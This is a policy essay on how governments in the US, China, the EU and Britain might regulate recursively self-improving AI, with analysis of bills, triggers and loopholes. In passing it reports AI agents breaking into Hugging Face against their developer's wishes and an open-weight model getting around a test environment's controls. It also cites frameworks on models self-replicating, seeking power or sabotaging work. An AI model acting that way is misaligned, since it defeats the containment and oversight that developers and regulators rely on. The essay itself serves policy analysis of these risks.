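OpenAI opposes "fully autonomous RSI" until it can be done safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A law that applied only to "fully" autonomous RSI would encourage developers to appoint a nominal approver. Suppose a researcher approves 1,000 proposals from agents in an eight-hour day. She has about 29 seconds for each, but every approval is recorded as a human decision. Naming her as the responsible person helps only if she has the time and knowledge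 to refuse. Inspectors could ask her to explain a random sample of her decisions, or slip flawed proposals into the queue and count how many she approves.

Outside evaluators could do this work if they had enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and unfinished models. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can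 disclose the refusal. This restriction affects the kind of evidence that would most directly show that approval is nominal, such as an employee's admission that she no longer understands what she approves.

A developer could also divide the work among models. If one model selects the data, another designs the training method and a third grades the results, the developer can argue that no single system trained the successor. Defining an "AI system" as all the models and tools that work on a shared task would close most of this gap. A subtler method is to split the successor into a series of small updates. Eight updates that each improve a model's score by 10% would more than double it if the gains compound, yet none of them would look like a new generation. The law would therefore have to add up all the changes since the last review.

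### Reporting how much research AI directs

Some of these problems arise because a trigger is either on or off. Developers could instead report the share of research compute that AI directs, one of the figures that Sarma and colleagues found missing. If a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on experiments in a month, and 600 of them go to experiments that agents designed, the share is 60%. One agent's overnight tuning would barely change the share, while the loop with an uninformed approver would push it toward 100%, provided that the rule classifies experiments by who designed them rather than who approved them.

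The definition would still need care. If a person asks for a faster training method and an agent runs 500 variants, counting them all as human-directed would keep the reported share near zero at a company where agents do almost everything. A better definition would count every run whose design an agent chose, whatever goal it was given. A developer could also lower the share without reducing the agents' work. Another 1,000 units on one large experiment that people designed would cut it from 60% to 30%, so regulators would need the absolute amounts as well. Compute is also a poor measure of ideas, because a person's best suggestion may need only one small test.

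A rising share could lead to closer inspection before it led to any restriction. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal that combines shared measures of progress toward RSI with human-oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI doesn't intend this as a licensing system. Its separate proposal for American law would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but the center could not block a model. thezvi broadly welcomes this but asks what happens if an evaluation comes back "flashing red", and expects the government would then act even without specific authority. Amodei would give it that authority. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that Amodei wants regulators to be able to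 block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

### Research moved abroad

All five triggers fail if the research takes place where the law does not apply. If the duty depended on the location of the data center, a company could avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary run the automated training and then bringing the finished model home. The legislature could instead make the parent company responsible for everything it controls, and require anyone who sells a model in the country to provide records of how it was developed.

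This would still miss a foreign developer that keeps its best models for its own research and sells nothing abroad. Regulating that developer would require its own government's cooperation. OpenAI's international proposal would help with measurement, since regulators in different countries could compare the figures they receive. But each government would decide whether and how to write the standards into its own law, so a government that wanted to attract the research could adopt the same measurements and choose a looser trigger.

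## Laws and bills in the United States

In December 2026 the United States had no federal statute on self-improving AI. It had a voluntary accord between the president and six companies, state laws on frontier models in general, and several federal bills and proposals that would go much further. The table lists the main measures, roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | Rule on self-improving AI | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
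|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing specific | None | Signed in September |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Shared measures of progress toward RSI | A federal testing center that could not block models | A company's proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
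| Frontier Act | Nothing specific in July; disclosure and audits in a planned revision | Commerce Department | Introduced; under revision |
| Amodei's outline | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build others | Public authorities | A proposal, not a bill |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A ban until an agency approves | New agency | Announced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on advanced development, then approval | New department | In committee |

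### The case for voluntary measures

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Trump thinks the companies have too much to lose to be careless. Common Dreams quotes him telling reporters that day that "their companies are at stake" and that they would be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson also hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. He had argued two weeks earlier that Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology. Both men warn that heavy regulation would hold back American companies, partly because of competition with China. According to WLRN's *With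 doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Trump has gone further and called the idea that AI could take over the world a "hoax".

A company would suffer if people traced a disaster to its model, but it would also get most of the benefit of building a self-improving system first, while a loss of control would harm everyone. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents out of Hugging Face, but the agents broke in anyway. Companies also can't police each other's automated research without seeing it, and they guard that research more closely than almost anything else.

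Johnson's point about expertise is a reasonable argument against Congress writing technical rules itself, but Congress could leave them to an expert agency, as it does with aircraft and medicines. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), Amodei uses the same two industries to argue that even if most companies act safely, one that breaks the rules is enough to put the public at risk. He welcomed the accord but doesn't consider self-regulation sufficient.

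Any bill with a licensing system would also contradict the administration's stated policy. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, although it includes measures against national security risks.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June 2026. In the passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to treat recursive self-improvement as "an urgent priority" and to develop standards for independent assessments, so that policymakers can follow progress toward it. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the center, which could recommend safeguards but not require them.

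Ball had argued against early standards in February, before he worked at OpenAI, but he called the June proposal reasonable. He thought a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests was the best way to avoid a licensing regime. Trump had just signed an executive order that made the testing process classified, and Ball worried that the process could become a permit system in practice.

OpenAI says there should be "meaningful accountability mechanisms" for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations, but it doesn't specify what should happen if a developer rejects the center's recommendations.

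thezvi considers the blueprint a serious starting point and still has several worries about it. Fines of a million dollars, and probably even a billion, would not be enough without a way to force compliance. An administration could enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress might also weaken state rules that are already compromises, take away the states' power to write better ones, and then treat the problem as solved.

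By September, OpenAI was asking Congress to act before it adjourned. In the meantime, Lehane wants states to adopt similar safeguards that Congress can later write into federal law, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He says the recent jump in capabilities is why OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before.

### What the state laws reach

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

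New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq, also covers internal use. But neither law requires a developer to report how much of its research is directed by AI, or to have a person approve a successor model. A company whose AI agents designed 90% of its experiments could comply with SB 53 if it assessed the risks, followed its own framework and reported serious incidents. The penalty for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

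Independent audits would make the companies' reports more credible. Two further California bills would increase the supply of auditors, and both had passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them on September 9. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and would set rules on their independence and accountability. About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

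SB 813 resembles the private verification that Ball has proposed, and is open to LawAI's objection that verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. As Lehane describes them, neither California bill specifically addresses self-improvement. They would be relevant to it mainly if another law required the auditors to check who or what is directing the research.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state measure on which OpenAI based its federal framework, and apparently the one the framework follows most closely. thezvi would want a federal law to go further than SB 315 before states gave up their own powers in exchange for it.

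### Emergency power in the Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on July 23, 2026. It came out of a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the Frontier Act would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organizations to assess the developers.

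According to WLRN, the commerce secretary would also be able to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties if the company refused to comply.

"Imminent" describes a model that is about to attack a power grid better than it describes recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company trains a new model every two months, each somewhat better at research than the last, and its staff stop understanding the research at the sixth model. The second and third models might not pose an imminent catastrophe, even though they are steps toward one. By the time the danger was plainly imminent, the secretary might have about two months' warning or none. The secretary could argue that a process can be imminently dangerous before any single model is, but the company would probably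 contest that in court.

The power would also depend on who held it, and an administration that regards these fears as a hoax might never use it.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, criticizes a similar limit in an industry draft bill from October 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he said it is the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. The draft would restrict the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they pose imminent catastrophic harm, and it would override certain state AI laws.

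Trahan's planned revision of the Frontier Act would address self-improvement more directly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for RSI, which they describe as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. This is wider than the fully autonomous definition, so the requirements could apply while people were still part of the process. The final text would still have to settle how much involvement counts as "little", and whether approving hundreds of proposals a day would qualify. Trahan released an outline on November 19, but not the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and she may go ahead without him.

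Two other bipartisan bills would be useful but are less specific. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, which helps only after someone has noticed a problem. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote in September, arguing that industry-led evaluations are not enough.

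### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's outline of November 30, 2026, falls between an emergency power and a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says progress has to slow enough for developers to proceed safely. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet to continue.

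The speed limit is a compulsory version of Anthropic's own 14-day wait, extended to 60 to 90 days. NTV reports that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. Even if AI could design and train a successor in a day, the wait would allow each model's skill to feed into the next only four to six times a year.

He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Otherwise, companies can use compliance with a safety law as a defense against lawsuits.

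*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they do too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so a case-by-case system could give a dangerous project official approval. This objection applies to most licensing systems, including those in the bills below.

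Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals, given the company's record. Common Dreams quotes his suggestion to test this by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in late September. There appears to be no report that he had introduced it by early December, and the public details come from a summary he gave to CNBC. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency has approved the activity.

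This makes it a licensing system with a default ban. A new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each developer would report directly to the agency. Developers would need extensive liability insurance. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system.

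Khanna's reason for the bill is that people could lose control of such systems, which he calls a "civilizational extinction risk". He says he based it on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives. Embedded auditors would address one complaint about the current voluntary arrangements, because they would report to a public body and the company could not decide what they reported.

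The ban's effect depends on whether the bill uses the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, the narrow one, or something in between. Even a definition in between could cover safety research. The agency could approve such research, but it would need enough experts to do so quickly.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement and an agency that could block releases and order shutdowns, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

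### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment.

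The bill would restrict self-improvement in two ways. Its pause would stop the training of successors, whoever directs it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to modify their own functions. Casar says in a press release carried by the Orlando Advocate that the bill would halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans".

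The pause would be very broad. According to The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Frontier Act's threshold. The secretary would adjust that number every year, which should keep it from going out of date as fixed limits do. Companies could not modify or fine-tune the covered systems during the pause. Read literally, this rule would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault.

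The precursor clause could reach even further. An agent that rewrites its own tools arguably modifies its own functions, and the same list includes the ability to deceive people. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, so its reach depends heavily on how the department would apply these terms. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* similarly notes that the permanent ban would require regulators to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence.

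The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Sanders argues that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control should not be allowed to make their products more advanced. Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not take the gamble. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others object that a domestic pause without an international agreement would only hold back American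 companies. Under the bill, the government would have to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin whether or not one was reached.

The bill was still in committee when Congress neared the end of its term. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to.

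The industry has wanted federal limits on state AI laws for some time. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

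The administration has also opposed state bills directly. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

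Section 9(b) of the Frontier Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would probably bar a state from requiring companies to report how much of their research AI directs. The June draft limited its preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. One signer, Fiefia, calls three years "a lifetime in AI".

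Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues for a single standard. He warned at a panel that states could adopt conflicting definitions and that compliance would be hardest for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

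The concern about small businesses matters little for self-improving AI, because the rules would apply to a handful of very large developers. The concern about definitions is stronger. If California classified experiments by who designed them and New York by who approved them, the same company might truthfully tell one state that AI directed 70% of its research and tell the other 5%. A common federal measure would prevent that and could still let states decide what to require at a given level.

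Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Loss of control over a self-improving system would clearly be a federal matter under this division. The dispute is therefore largely about what happens while Congress does nothing, and whether a weak federal law should prevent a state from passing a stronger one.

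Trahan's revision would make section 9(b) a floor, so states could keep more protective laws but not weaker ones. It won't always be obvious which law is more protective. For example, a state might require monthly reports on automated research without an audit, while the federal law required an audited report once a year. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave fewer such conflicts for the courts.

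Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported an AI law, it would need at least four Republican senators to pass and 11 to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so a ceiling on state rules is probably the most valuable thing Democrats could offer Trump for his signature, and setting a floor instead would remove most of that offer.

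## Why countries would write different rules

A US federal law on automated research would apply to companies that Congress can summon and inspectors can visit. Most other governments have no such companies in their jurisdiction. A Reuters report that NDTV published in September 2026 describes the United States and China as the two main drivers of frontier AI, so they would probably get most of the taxes, jobs and military advantage from self-improving systems. A country with no frontier developer would be harmed by a loss of control but get few of those gains. It therefore has more reason to want strict rules, but it has less power to enforce them because the developers are based elsewhere.

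Regulators also have less control over foreign research than over foreign products. They can test a foreign product or keep it out of their market, but a model that a company uses only to design its successor may never leave one data center. British testers, for instance, can examine an unreleased American model only if the developer gives them access, and even the developer's consent may not be enough. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, which summarizes an investor's annual report on the industry, reports that the White House requires leading laboratories to pass an American security review before they give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute.

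That review shows a government treating frontier AI as a security asset, and China does the same. According to etnet, China has begun to control exports of core AI technology and has undone Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Trivium China (2026) reports that in April 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six categories of threat, along with terrorism and espionage. China's security services also use AI. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* describes population-wide profiling by the Ministry of Public Security and platforms that flag possible unrest. A state with this much at stake probably won't let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

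Governments also fear different harms. When Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could lead to human extinction, Chen published an essay on AI's dangers that did not mention extinction. Thorbecke reports in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's top concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability, with cyber threats second. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that he saw hostile uses of AI as a danger to political, institutional and ideological security. A government with these fears will first regulate the AI content that reaches the public and who can use AI for an attack, while a government that fears losing control of successor models has to regulate the laboratories that develop them.

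### China's warnings and its binding rules

China's strongest statements about loss of control are in documents with little or no legal force.

| Text | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, two versions | September 2024 and September 2025 | Guidance, without penalties |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document, without penalties of its own |
| Basic security requirements for agents | Ordered by August 2026 | Mandatory once in force |
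| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Binding for services to the public |
| Measures on labeling AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 | Binding |
| *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion" | November 2026 | None |

The 2024 framework, issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, did not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. In the 2025 version, AI could first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. This is close to the fast scenario for RSI. NDTV reports that the new version also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A third version may exist. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) reproduces a ChatGPT answer that dates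 one to September 14, 2026, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence.

The opinions on AI agents are more practical. They ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They also say users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. When an agent does AI research, its user is the developer, so this principle could support a rule that staff must approve each successor. But in Chinese administrative practice, an "opinion" states policy for officials and companies and normally leaves enforcement to other rules.

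China is preparing those other rules. *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, mentions a mandatory national standard on the security of agents. The verb it uses for the standard's status (*xiada*) usually means that the authorities have ordered a standard, which can happen well before it takes effect. The binding measures on generative AI exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover an agent that trains the next model inside a Chinese laboratory.

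At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, which put that principle into the Party's most authoritative language. He also compared AI to a horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day and must run both fast and steadily. Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the Party journal's website, explains that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. Officials can therefore quote Xi in support of either speed or caution. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that, two months after the speech, Beijing rejected American calls to slow down.

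In mid-November *Qiushi* went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article contains no call to slow down, and it may be the journal's own view. Even so, it is quite a change from a June essay on the journal's website, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026), which described AI as a production tool without consciousness and treated the fear of machines replacing people as a misunderstanding.

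Chinese specialists don't agree with each other either. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first. According to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he would restrict only systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own goals. Although Gao generally opposes limits, his wording is rather similar to that of Representative Khanna's bill in the United States, which would ban models that change their core objectives. Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher on AI ethics and safety, argues in People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down slightly and get the safety foundations right.

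China may settle some of this with a general AI law. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that the country was speeding up its research on one. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with ties to the intelligence services, also wants faster legislation, because "technology runs ahead and institutions behind". But the threats he names in Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) are deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, and his main remedy is a national network that uses AI to detect risks. If the drafters share his priorities, the law could strictly regulate how AI is used in society but barely regulate automated research.

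### The European Union's market rule

The European Union (EU) has binding rules for companies that place powerful models on its market, wherever the companies are based. Its AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. No article of the Act deals specifically with RSI.

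The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control, for every model with systemic risk. The Code also lists capabilities that can create such risks, including the ability to automate AI research and to self-improve. Signatories must protect models against insider threats, which include models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage the company's work.

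A company that signs the Code therefore has to ask whether its model could automate research, but it doesn't have to report how much research the model already does or get approval for a successor.

The EU's AI Act is weakest on models that never reach the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before release. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, also exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission could argue that a model which designs a commercial successor is essential to that product. The company would answer that the successor is the product and that the Act already covers it. If the company's reading prevailed, an internal research model could go through several generations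 before EU law applied to any of them.

The Code partly fills this gap, but only for models that a company intends to sell. It asks for lighter evaluations at set points during development, which the company can define by time, compute or stage of training. The regulator might therefore learn of a dangerous capability in these models before release.

### Britain's testing without a law

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, mostly by agreement with their developers. The institute has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. Hosting a developer can also give a country little control over it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and much of the relevant compute may be elsewhere.

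Voluntary testing lets the institute change its tests as soon as models change, without waiting for Parliament, and companies may show more to a body that can't fine them. But they may show less whenever that suits them or Washington objects. The institute can test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without permission from the developer or its government. According to NDTV, one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of one of the institute's test environments in August 2026. The systems of most interest for RSI are unreleased, however, and to test those the institute depends on both the company and its government.

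### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

OpenAI's proposal of September 21, 2026 leaves each government free to write its own law but offers them all the same measuring tools. According to Infocom, frontier companies and governments would share technical methods for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are good enough. They would also share measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement and a method for weighing the benefits and risks of automated research. Adoption would be optional, and OpenAI rules out using the standards for licensing, approval or mandatory review of models before release.

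The company sees three problems with purely national efforts: evaluation and reporting rules differ between countries, countries acting separately find it hard to coordinate, and few countries have people who know how frontier models work. Different rules don't only add paperwork; they also make test results hard to compare. Suppose one regulator gives a model a day and $1,000 of compute to improve a smaller model, while another gives it a week and $10,000. The same model could fail the first test and pass the second, and its developer would naturally cite the first. Neither regulator could tell from the other's report whether models in the two countries were equally close to RSI.

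The Chinese writers Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026) make part of the same complaint in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*. They list fragmented rules among the problems of global AI governance, want countries to coordinate their technical standards, and recommend "trigger-based" supervision. Their essay appeared in People's Daily, which suggests that common measurement is at least a respectable idea in Beijing.

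It is less clear who would run the system. OpenAI wants the United States to lead because, in words quoted by Mint, its industry is "at the technical frontier" and the country has a privileged position in finance, trade and defense. The work would build on existing AI safety institutes. Infocom's list of these includes institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya and India, but none from China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that the company supported a US-led body with China as a member. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* instead describes American standards as a model for democracies. If only democracies adopted those standards, China's frontier developers, the second-largest group, would not be measured against them.

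The September proposal also gives a reluctant government little reason to join. In a July op-ed, Sam Altman had proposed that a US-led forum make AI technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That would give a country without its own frontier models a reason to join, but it would give China little incentive.

Common measurement could still make stricter rules possible. In its policy plan, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Governments would need comparable figures before they could agree on when to do so. IFP similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on the technical means of verification.

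### The case for variety

Nobody has yet tried any of the possible triggers for a special rule on RSI. If every country adopted the same trigger and it missed the most important cases, every country would miss them. Suppose instead that Britain required reports on the share of compute that AI directs, while Canada required human approval for each successor. After two years, regulators could see which rule companies evaded and which one blocked harmless work. A country can also correct its own law faster than a treaty organization with fifty members can correct a shared standard.

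National rules also offer local accountability. People who dislike one can vote out the government that wrote it, but few voters could name the members of an international technical committee. Countries may also reasonably trust different institutions. In the Beijing Youth Daily commentary *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, Yu (2026) argues that the people and companies that control AI are more frightening than AI itself. He thinks Westerners are more anxious because they don't expect their governments to restrain rich companies, whereas Chinese people expect the state to step in. His flattering picture of the Chinese state may be wrong, but it helps explain why his readers wouldn't want an American company to define the safety measures.

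China has some reason to distrust American leadership. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says that three successive American administrations have treated China as the United States' most important competitor in AI. The second Trump administration has reportedly considered a ban on Chinese large models. Beijing could see a US-led safety standard as another way to keep Chinese products out. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong (2026) objects to countries that stretch the concept of national security and put their own security above that of others. He also considers EU regulation too strict for innovation and American policy too lax on safety.

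Distrust of industry also has a basis, since a developer that helps design the measure of RSI can favor one on which its own systems score low. Formal standards bodies offer some protection. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions that the company takes part in the AI committee of two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC. National delegations vote in that committee, and China is a member. But an ISO standard commonly takes about three years, and frontier models now change within months.

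The argument for letting countries experiment is weaker for self-improving AI than for speed limits, because a failure in one country would harm others. If Canada's rule failed and a self-improving system escaped control there, the damage would spread beyond Canada. Different rules are safest where a failure would be small and reversible, as with reporting forms, audit methods and the choice of supervisor. They are much riskier when countries decide whether to let a system train its successors without people. Countries can also learn from experiments only if the results can be compared, which is a good reason to use common measures even under different laws. OpenAI's proposal gets this split between common measures and national laws roughly right, but it doesn't settle what happens when one country measures a danger and decides to do nothing.

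### A developer that moves its research

Suppose a developer's home country adopts Amodei's longest waiting period, so that a new model can't help build the next for 90 days. If the research for each generation takes 60 days and work on the next stops during the wait, the company needs 150 days per generation and finishes four generations in two years. In a country with no waiting period, it could finish twelve.

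Automation makes it easier for a company to move its research abroad. If agents do the research, the company can copy the models and code to a foreign data center and leave most of its staff at home, whereas relocating an ordinary laboratory means persuading hundreds of researchers to move their families. The company still needs enough chips and electricity in the new country, which rules out most countries.

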